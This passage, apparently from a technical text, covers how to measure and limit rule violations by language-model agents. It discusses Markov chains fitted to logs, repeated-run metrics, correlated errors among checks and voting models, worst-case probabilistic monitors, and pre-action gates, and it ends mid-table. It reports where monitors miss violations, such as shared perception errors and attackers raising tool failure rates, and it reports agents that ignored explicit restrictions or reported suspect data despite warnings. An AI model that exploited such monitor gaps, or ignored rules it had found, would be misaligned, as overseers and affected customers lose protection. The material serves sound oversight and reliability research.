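The Markov chains in earlier sections came from a confusion matrix, a known controller and a model of the world. Developers of a language-model agent usually have none of these, but they have logs of past runs. They can use the logs to estimate how often the agent moves from one situation to another, and then calculate the probability of a violation. They can also count violations directly in repeated runs. Either way, they need very many runs if violations are rare.

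### Turning logs into a Markov chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that fits a Markov chain to an agent's logs in three steps:

1. Describe each logged step by features such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the agent was retrying. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a working state, such as "planning" or "retrying".
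2. Count how often the agent moved from each state to each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. Add two absorbing end states, one for success and one for failure.

The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

(c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

Here c_ij is the number of recorded moves from i to j, c_i is the total number of recorded moves from i, and m is the number of working states. The 2 stands for the two end states. Adding 1 to every count (Laplace smoothing) keeps the method from treating a move as impossible just because the logs don't contain it. If an agent with two working states made 100 moves from one of them and none was a violation, the estimated probability of a violation from that state is 1/104, or about 1%.

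TraceToChain's end states record whether the agent completed its task. Estimating the compliance rate requires a separate state for violations, because an agent can complete its task and still break a rule.

The logs may not show which runs belong in the violation state. If the lookup tool returns an outdated record with a normal risk level, the refund looks proper in the refund agent's log. To label that run correctly, someone has to compare the payment with the customer's true record.

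### A worked example

Suppose the refund agent has two working states, normal work and the state just after a tool error. Success here means that the run ends without a violation. The probabilities of each move are invented:

| Present state | Normal work | Tool error | Success | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Tool error | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

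The matrix Q contains only the moves between working states, which are the first two columns of numbers. The fundamental matrix is

N = (I − Q)^(−1)

where I is the identity matrix. N equals the sum I + Q + Q² + Q³ and so on. Since Q^t gives the probability of being in each working state after t steps, the sum gives the average number of visits to each state before the run ends. In the example:

| Starting state | Visits to normal work | Visits to tool error |
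|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 4.44 | 0.56 |
| Tool error | 3.33 | 1.67 |

To get the probability of a violation, multiply the visits to each state by the probability of a violation from that state, then add the results. For a run that starts in normal work, this is

4.44 × 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.10 = 0.10

The compliance rate is therefore 90%. More than half of the risk comes from the tool-error state, although the agent spends only about a ninth of its steps there.

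Now suppose the tool fails twice as often. The probability of moving from normal work to a tool error rises to 0.20, and the probability of staying in normal work falls to 0.60. The average run then has 4 visits to normal work and 1 to the tool-error state, so the probability of a violation is

4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.14

The compliance rate falls to 86%, even though the agent is no more likely than before to break the rule in either state.

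*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also approximates the effect of a small change by multiplying the number of visits to the changed state by the probability that has moved and by the difference in risk between the old and new destinations. With 4.44 visits, a probability shift of 0.10, and risks of 20% from the tool-error state and 10% from normal work, the estimated increase is 4.44 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 4.4 percentage points. The exact increase is 4 points. The paper recommends such estimates for deciding which changes warrant new tests. They can't replace the tests, because an agent may respond to frequent faults in ways that the old logs don't contain.

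### Testing the chain

TraceToChain fits a second chain that also uses the previous state, to test whether the present state alone is enough to predict the next one. The second chain has more probabilities to adjust, so it always fits the logs at least as well. To account for this, the test uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each additional probability. TraceToChain rejects the simpler chain if the second chain improves the fit by more than the penalty.

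A timing test compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts. It rejects the chain if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. An engineer should use the chain only if it passes both this test and the memory test. On 15 sets of artificial logs from a process with a longer memory, the timing test accepted every chain, though the memory test rejected them all.

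Neither test compares the predicted number of violations with the actual number, and the timing test uses only successful runs. A chain could pass both and still give a wrong estimate of violation risk, for example if violations become more likely late in a run.

The paper also generated 400 artificial runs for each of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct and AutoGPT. It fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and used the other half to test the chain's predictions of the probability of having succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest error for any framework was 5.3 percentage points. With only 200 runs in each half, chance alone could explain errors of this size. They are tolerable in an estimate of task success, but a similar error would make an estimate of a 1% violation rate useless.

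These artificial runs came from Markov chains, with some noise added to the step descriptions. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a chain where one exists, but they don't show that real agents behave like Markov chains. Agents whose early errors make later ones more likely may not behave that way. The method has yet to be validated on raw runs from τ-bench or SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, because it first needs consistent descriptions of their steps.

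### Predicting a violation during a run

Clustering can put steps that matter for a rule in the same state as steps that don't. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the states from the rule itself. For example, a household robot might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard breaks this rule into three true-or-false statements: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and ten minutes have passed. Each combination of true and false is a state, so there are at most eight, and ProbGuard removes the impossible ones. It then counts the moves between states in recorded runs and applies smoothing only to possible moves.

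Some rules set a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds when a traffic light ahead is yellow. For these rules, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. If the countdown ends before the car stops, the chain enters a violation state.

During a run, ProbGuard identifies the agent's current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. It intervenes if this probability is below a chosen threshold. In the refund example, the probability is 90% during normal work and 80% after a tool error, so with a threshold of 85%, ProbGuard would intervene after every tool error.

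ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the household chains needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving chains needed 185 to 1,016, under a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored rule. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. The guarantee also assumes that the yes-or-no statements capture everything that affects the agent's next move.

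Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation. The table shows how long before the violation the warning came, and how often ProbGuard gave a false alarm in safe runs:

| Threshold for staying safe | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms |
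|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 s | 6.2 s | 15.8 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.3 s | 23.0 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 s | 15.8 s | 38.7 s | 100% |

ProbGuard gave its longest warnings at a threshold where it also raised an alarm in every safe run, so those warnings are the least informative. At the only threshold without false alarms, it gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. The shortest warning was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds ProbGuard needs for its calculation.

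ProbGuard also reads the state of the road from Apollo's own perception software. If that software misses a red light, ProbGuard misses it too, so it can't reliably catch violations that start with a perception error.

The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Without ProbGuard, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4% of its tasks. With a threshold of 90%, stopping the robot at each alarm reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the robot completed only 10.4% of its tasks. Adding a warning to the model's instructions instead reduced unsafe runs by 65%, to 14.1%, and the robot completed 47.7% of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues caution that the 65% figure comes from a single household study and that run-time monitors offer guarantees only for single steps or short periods.

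### Repeated runs of the same task

Developers can also measure reliability without a model by running each task several times. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If it succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes. The result for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

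The estimate for a single task can be very imprecise. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. The formula gives it a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate were 80% and the runs were independent, that chance would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. The formula gives the right answer on average over many experiments, but ten runs are too few to estimate the probability of eight successes in a row.

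According to *Beyond pass@1*, τ-bench introduced the measure in 2024, when GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs and had a pass^20 of only 17.6%.

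If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, a success rate of 66.5% would give a pass^20 of about 0.03%. The actual figure is far higher because the tasks vary in difficulty, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on almost half of them. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such variation can only raise pass^k above the value for equally hard tasks, and suggests using the gap to detect it.

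The same measure works for compliance if c counts the runs without a violation. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, applied it to 110 harmless office requests that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. For example, an agent asked to schedule a meeting about an employee's resignation might reveal the resignation in a shared calendar. Each model attempted each task five times, and stopping to ask the user counted as safe:

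| Model | Tasks with no violation in five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% |

These figures don't estimate compliance in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. A language model judged the runs and agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 90% of the cases they checked. Judging errors matter more when every run must be clean. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe runs at random, a perfectly compliant agent would be judged clean on all five runs only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

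GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in at least one run on each of 30 tasks, and the researchers examined one such run per task. In 15 of these runs, the model found an explicit restriction but didn't apply it. It failed to find the decisive evidence in only one run. Most of these violations would therefore count towards the estimate of w, the probability of a violation that no misreading caused.

### Consistency and compliance

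Rabanser and colleagues measured whether agents get the same result each time they attempt a task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

The researchers ran each task five times with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Outcome consistency remained low for all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly in 24 months, while compliance improved much more clearly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks.

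These results are compatible because consistency and compliance measure different things. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, its consistency score falls from 0.36 to 0. An agent that breaks a rule every time is perfectly consistent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that always give the same wrong answer.

Inconsistency in the order of actions is more directly relevant to rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents used similar types of action from run to run but varied the order more. An agent that verifies the customer and opens the order in every run can still break a rule when it opens the order first.

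### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
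| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A small sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare. To check their simulated customers, Li, Ko and colleagues had two people review 60 replies that the software had labelled as consistent with the customer's information. Both reviewers agreed with all 60 labels, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels extended down to 94%. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies similar reasoning to algorithms that learn which actions are safe, since the true average cost can be above the limit even if every observed cost is the same and below it.

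If one violation occurs during the test, the number of runs required rises to about 4.7/p, or roughly 4,700 for a limit of 0.1%. Passing is therefore hard even for good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would complete 2,995 runs without a violation only 22% of the time.

Comparing two agents takes even more data. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, recorded safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with one set of instructions and 1 of 72 without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. A developer would need roughly 23,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests for such comparisons.

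Repeating a few tasks many times doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always breaks a rule on one type of task, which makes up one task in 1,000, and never breaks it otherwise. Its violation rate is 0.1%. If a developer picks 100 tasks at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 90% chance that none of the tasks is of that type. The developer would then have 3,000 runs without a violation, which would seem to rule out a rate of 0.1%.

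The runs also have to give the agent a chance to break the rule. If one refund request in 20 comes from an ineligible customer, collecting 2,995 such requests takes about 60,000 ordinary runs. Developers can create test cases with ineligible customers instead, but these may lack the outdated records and crowded screens that cause misreadings in practice. If the checker misses half of all violations, 2,995 clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 0.2%.

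A fitted Markov chain uses the data more efficiently, because every visit to a risky state counts as a trial, even if several visits occur in one run. But it still needs enough visits to estimate the probability of the final move into a violation. Suppose the refund agent's logs contain 1,000 moves from the tool-error state, none of them into a violation. Without smoothing, the estimated probability of a violation from that state is zero. With smoothing, it is 1/1,004, or about 0.1%, which comes entirely from the 1 that smoothing adds to the violation count. If the true probability is 0.01%, the smoothed estimate is ten times too high.

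## Failures that occur together

Showing that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no violations. Developers could avoid some of this testing by combining checks whose error rates they already know, but they can multiply those rates only if the errors are independent. Suppose two checks review every refund before the agent pays it, and each misses 10% of the improper ones. If their errors are independent, both checks miss 1% of improper refunds (0.1 × 0.1). If both read the same outdated record, they will tend to miss the same refunds, and could both miss as many as 10%.

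The individual miss rates p₁ and p₂ therefore aren't enough to calculate the joint rate. The calculation also needs the correlation between the errors, ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally accurate checks always miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

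For two checks that each miss 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of only 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in the nuclear industry have long had to estimate how often backup equipment fails together. The beta-factor model, one of the simplest methods, splits the failure probability Q of each component into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. It assumes that the shared cause makes every component in the group fail at once. For two checks,

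joint miss rate ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q is 10% and β is 0.2, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.08², or about 2.6%. Only a fifth of each check's misses have a shared cause, but this fifth accounts for three quarters of the joint misses. A third check of the same kind would lower the rate only to 2.05%, and no number of such checks could lower it below 2%. Removing the shared cause, for example by having one check look up the record in another source, would lower the rate for two checks to 0.64%.

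The effect on compliance depends on how often the checks have something to catch. In the earlier example, a misreading led to a forbidden act on 0.4% of steps. If there are no other causes of violations, two checks that each miss 10% of these acts give the following results:

| How the checks fail | Joint miss rate | Compliance rate over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 99.6% |
| With a shared fraction of 0.2 | 2.6% | 98.9% |
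| Always together | 10% | 96.1% |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that plant operators have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with more detailed ones, though it can still be useful when data are scarce. Its main weakness is that it ignores causes that affect some components but not all. This matters for a vote among three AI models, which fails even if only two make the same mistake. The NRC's own models use alpha factors, which are the fractions of recorded failure events that involved exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

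Components with different designs can fail from the same cause. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one system at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Similarly, two different language models that read the same screenshot can both fail because of a problem with that screenshot.

### The case for voting

Developers can also call a language model several times with the same question and take the most common answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes a system that splits a task into small actions, makes five calls for each and groups replies with the same meaning. If each of n calls is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that a majority is wrong is

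the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2

If each call has a 5% error rate and errors are independent, the chance that a majority of calls are wrong is 0.12% for five calls and about one in a million for 13. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million for a version that starts with five calls and adds more, up to 13, when the replies disagree. According to its appendix, the error rates were calculated with the binomial formula, which assumes independence, so they aren't separate evidence that the errors are independent.

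The paper does consider correlated errors. It reports a correlation of 0.42 between calls, which fell to 0.18 when the researchers varied the randomness of the replies and to about 0.08 when they used models from different families. It concludes that 0.08 is well within tolerance, but its own formula for correlated errors contradicts this:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent calls) + ρ × p

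With a correlation of ρ = 0.08 and p = 5%, the bound for 13 calls is about 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Guaranteeing 3.4 errors per million would require a correlation below about 0.00005. Voting would still be worthwhile at a correlation of 0.08, since it would remove more than 90% of the errors.

Stopping early can also make the system accept a wrong answer, even when errors are independent. At least four of the first five calls would be wrong about 30 times per million. On a yes-or-no question, the wrong calls would all give the same answer, and the system would accept it without making more calls.

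There is better evidence for voting from a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi that takes just over a million moves. Each call chose a single move and received only the information needed for it. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

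p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 99%, a lead of three votes gives about one error per million moves, so the system would solve the puzzle without an error about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The researchers also discarded replies with warning signs, such as a formatting error, because these replies were more likely to share mistakes. Their system completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models that don't reason before answering.

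Voting removes random errors, but it works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. The puzzle suits the method because each call receives an exact description of the disks. But suppose the refund agent's lookup tool returns an outdated record, and 90% of calls wrongly conclude that the customer is eligible. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, it raises the chance of this systematic error from 90% to 99.9%.

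Majority voting can help one model much more than another with the same average error rate. If a model has a 5% chance of error each time it answers any question, taking the majority vote of five answers reduces its error rate to 0.12%. If it is always wrong on 5% of questions and always right on the rest, voting changes nothing. Developers can tell these cases apart by asking each test question several times.

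### How often models make the same mistake

Different models make some different systematic errors, which supports voting among them, but they also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

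Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for simulated independent voters with the same error patterns. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

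Ambiguous sentences may explain some of these shared errors, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But when the simulation accounted for the level of human disagreement, that disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap.

More recent models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%, 95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A vote can't choose an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy across all 330 problems couldn't exceed 94.8%. However, wrong answers to open-ended problems can differ, and an agent could treat that disagreement as a reason to stop.

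Chen also shows that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. An estimate based on all the pairs predicted that every model would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the actual rate. A simple example shows why. Suppose three checks each miss half of all cases, and any two of them miss the same quarter. Both of these patterns fit that description, if the four cases in each are equally likely:

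| Case | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three checks miss | No check misses |
| 2 | Only the first misses | The first and second miss |
| 3 | Only the second misses | The first and third miss |
| 4 | Only the third misses | The second and third miss |

All three checks miss together in a quarter of cases in pattern A but never in pattern B. An engineer who measured only pairs of checks couldn't tell the two patterns apart.

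### What different models add

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation but may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

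Lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of using checks from different model families. By the formula for joint misses, two checks that each miss 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.36, miss 4.2% together. If a developer replaces one with an equally accurate model from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, they miss 3.3% together. If the new model misses 15% at that same correlation, the joint rate is 4.3%.

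Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which would probably happen if both read the same outdated customer record.

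There is also evidence that a vote can improve on weak models in a perception task. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read hazard codes from images of the European Chemicals Agency's web pages. A run failed if the model's list of codes wasn't exactly right:

| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 |
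| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote of all three | 1 of 90 |

The vote did much better than the two weaker models but no better than the best one. If the two weaker models had erred independently, both would have failed in the same run about three times, and the vote would have failed each time. It failed only once, so their errors overlapped less than chance would predict. But the test used only nine chemicals, each repeated ten times, and all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical, so the test can't show how the models' errors would overlap on other pages.

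Tunctürk and colleagues also accounted for failures in the software that counts the votes. If the software works almost perfectly, they estimate the system fails in 3.6% to 6.2% of cases. If the software fails 5% of the time, the estimate rises to 8.3% to 10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone. Adding more models can't fix the counting failures, because every answer passes through the same software.

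### The worst case over all correlations

Developers rarely know how the errors of their own tools are correlated. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate the highest risk that any correlation would allow. Their monitor checks each action the agent proposes and blocks it if this worst-case risk is above a limit. Like the interval models described earlier, this method covers uncertainty about a single detector's error rates, but it also covers uncertainty about how the errors of several tools overlap.

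Engineers first test each tool on cases with known answers and use the number of failures to calculate an upper Clopper-Pearson bound on its failure rate. For example, if a redaction tool leaves sensitive data in 3 of 100 documents, its failure rate is at most 7.6% with 95% confidence. Classifiers give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a file is sensitive.

The monitor then follows these facts through the run, using a rule for each type of command:

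| Command | When the resulting file is sensitive |
|---|---|
| Copy a file | The original is sensitive |
| Combine two files | The first **or** the second is sensitive |
| Redact a file | The original is sensitive **and** the redaction fails |
| Create an empty file | Never |

Suppose an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these facts are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The combined file is sensitive with probability

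0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%

The transfer's worst-case risk is 30%. For an "and" rule, the risk is highest when the two facts coincide as often as possible. Here, that happens if the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, perhaps because the tool doesn't recognise the kind of data in it. The redacted file then has a 10% chance of being sensitive. For an "or" rule, the risk is highest when the two facts never coincide, so the probabilities add up to 10% + 20% = 30%. If the company blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more, it would block this one using the worst-case calculation but allow it using the independent calculation.

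Assuming that failures are independent can be much less accurate when an agent repeats a step. If an agent redacts the same file twice with a tool that fails 10% of the time, independence would make the probability that both passes fail 0.1², or 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true probability may still be 10%.

### From a linear program to a semidefinite one

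Longer runs contain many connected rules, so engineers need a general way to find the worst case. They can list every combination of true and false facts and treat the probability of each combination as an unknown. The task is to maximise the total probability of the combinations in which the agent sends sensitive data, under these conditions:

- No probability is negative, and they all add up to 1.
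- The combinations in which a fact is true have a total probability within that fact's bounds.
- Any combination that contradicts a rule has probability zero.

This is a linear program, because the total and all the conditions involve only sums of the unknowns. In the redaction example, one solution is:

| File A | Redaction | File B | Probability | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Fails | Not sensitive | 10% | Yes |
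| Sensitive | Works | Sensitive | 20% | Yes |
| Sensitive | Works | Not sensitive | 60% | No |
| Not sensitive | Works | Not sensitive | 10% | No |

The probabilities match all three starting figures, and the two rows with a leak add up to 30%.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together, which comes to 465 numbers for 30 facts. This is enough to express every rule, because they can split a rule with many inputs into a series of rules with two inputs each.

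They arrange these numbers in a matrix, which they require to be positive semidefinite. This means that the average square of any weighted sum of the facts, calculated from the matrix, is never negative. Every real probability distribution meets this condition, so the new problem, called a semidefinite program, can't give a bound below the exact worst case. Some matrices that meet the condition don't correspond to any real distribution, so the bound can be too high. The monitor may then block a safe action, but it won't allow one whose exact worst-case risk is over the limit.

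### Tests on recorded runs

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on shell commands from a benchmark called Intercode and on tool calls from another called ATBench. They compared it with three alternatives: applying a separate threshold to each fact, random sampling that assumes independence, and an earlier worst-case method called Praline. The table shows the share of runs with a worst-case risk above 50% that each method caught:

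| Method | Intercode | ATBench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | 70% | 95% |
| Independent sampling | 70% | 92% |
| Praline | 100% | 100% |
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% |

The semidefinite program averaged 0.2 seconds per run on Intercode, compared with 1 second for Praline. At the 50% limit, it did not block any runs with acceptable exact worst-case risk in either benchmark.

The independence assumption explains only part of the difference on Intercode. The sampling method also picked each fact's probability at random between its bounds, while the worst case uses the upper bound. When the sampling method used the upper bounds too, it caught 83% of the risky runs.

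Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. If several files tend to be sensitive together, the probability that at least one is sensitive is lower than if they were independent. The researchers tested this by specifying that all the input files were positively correlated. With a limit of 20%, only 61% of the runs that independent sampling blocked were really over the limit, compared with 98% for the semidefinite program, which can account for known correlations.

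These tests measure how well each method reproduces the exact worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent. The researchers generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates at random, and themselves added the final data transfer to the Intercode runs. They left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact calculation was too slow. In practice, the monitor would need a rule for every command, which is difficult when agents write their own scripts. The monitor's guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often.

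On long runs, the worst-case bound can approach 100% even if each individual risk is small. Suppose an agent combines files that are each sensitive with probability 2%:

| Files combined | Sensitive files always coincide | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 100% |

The worst-case bound is true but useless with 50 files, because the monitor would block the transfer no matter what limit is set. Engineers can lower the bound if they know how the files are related, but they can't learn this by testing a classifier on one file at a time. They need test cases that contain the same combinations of files the agent will handle.

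## Checks between observation and action

A perception error has to get past several stages before it breaks a rule. Developers can add a check when data arrive, just before the agent acts, or after the act:

| Position | What the check compares | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| When data arrive | A tool's reply with properties that any correct reply must have | Missing or contradictory data | False data that look consistent, and correct data that the agent then misreads |
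| Before the act | The proposed act with the rule and the known facts | Forbidden acts, including those by an agent that ignores the rule | Forbidden acts that seem proper because the facts are wrong |
| After the act | The expected state with the observed state | Acts that failed, only partly worked or hit the wrong target | Any violation that the act itself committed |

### When data arrive

After a silent failure, a tool's reply still looks normal, so detecting the failure often takes extra queries. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests SilentGuard, a system that sends such queries automatically.

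Suppose an agent queries a catalogue for the number of human tissue samples that come from the liver. The agent uses the wrong name for the liver filter, so the catalogue ignores it and returns a count of all 100 human samples. SilentGuard then requests the number of human samples that don't come from the liver and the total number of human samples. If the filter worked, the liver and non-liver counts would add up to the total. Because the catalogue ignores the filter again, they add up to 200 instead of 100, and the check fails.

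The researchers gave seven open models counting tasks with faults of this kind, and varied what happened after a failed check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers, average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| The agent gets a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| The software withholds the number | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

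Warned agents expressed less confidence but usually reported the suspect number anyway. Three newer models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of faulty runs without a check, and in at most 1.4% when the software withheld the number. A warning worked fairly well for one model (11% wrong) but not for the other two (54% and 63%).

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by stopping the agent from answering. Among the seven open models, correct answers in faulty runs fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy without faults stayed at 84.9%. This tradeoff suits a rule against improper refunds, because an agent without verified facts can decline to pay.

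The check also missed faults that left the counts consistent with each other. On six types of fault that the researchers added later, it reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 25%. An outdated customer record would probably pass too, because it doesn't contradict itself.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) presents a different check, which learns what normal replies look like and warns the agent about unusual ones. When Dip and colleagues tested it on the counting tasks, it flagged 6.2% of fault-free runs but only 3.5% of faulty ones, because the wrong counts looked normal.

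### Gates before an irreversible act

A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before the software carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where many tools accept any well-formed call. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a reservation exists but not whether the airline's rules allow the customer to cancel it. In 78% of failed runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

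The researchers wrote four gates, which are short programs that read the database without changing it:

- **Cancellation:** blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make it eligible.
- **Baggage:** blocks updates that charge wrongly for free bags or remove bags against the rules.
- **Passenger count:** blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- **Read first:** blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

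If a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If the gate's own code fails, the call goes ahead.

The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A second test with 750 runs showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was run only once. Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate blocked something, as one would expect if the gates caused it.

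These figures measure task success, and the study doesn't report a violation rate. It does report how often each gate was right, by comparing the blocked calls with a correct solution of the task:

| Gate | Blocked calls | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
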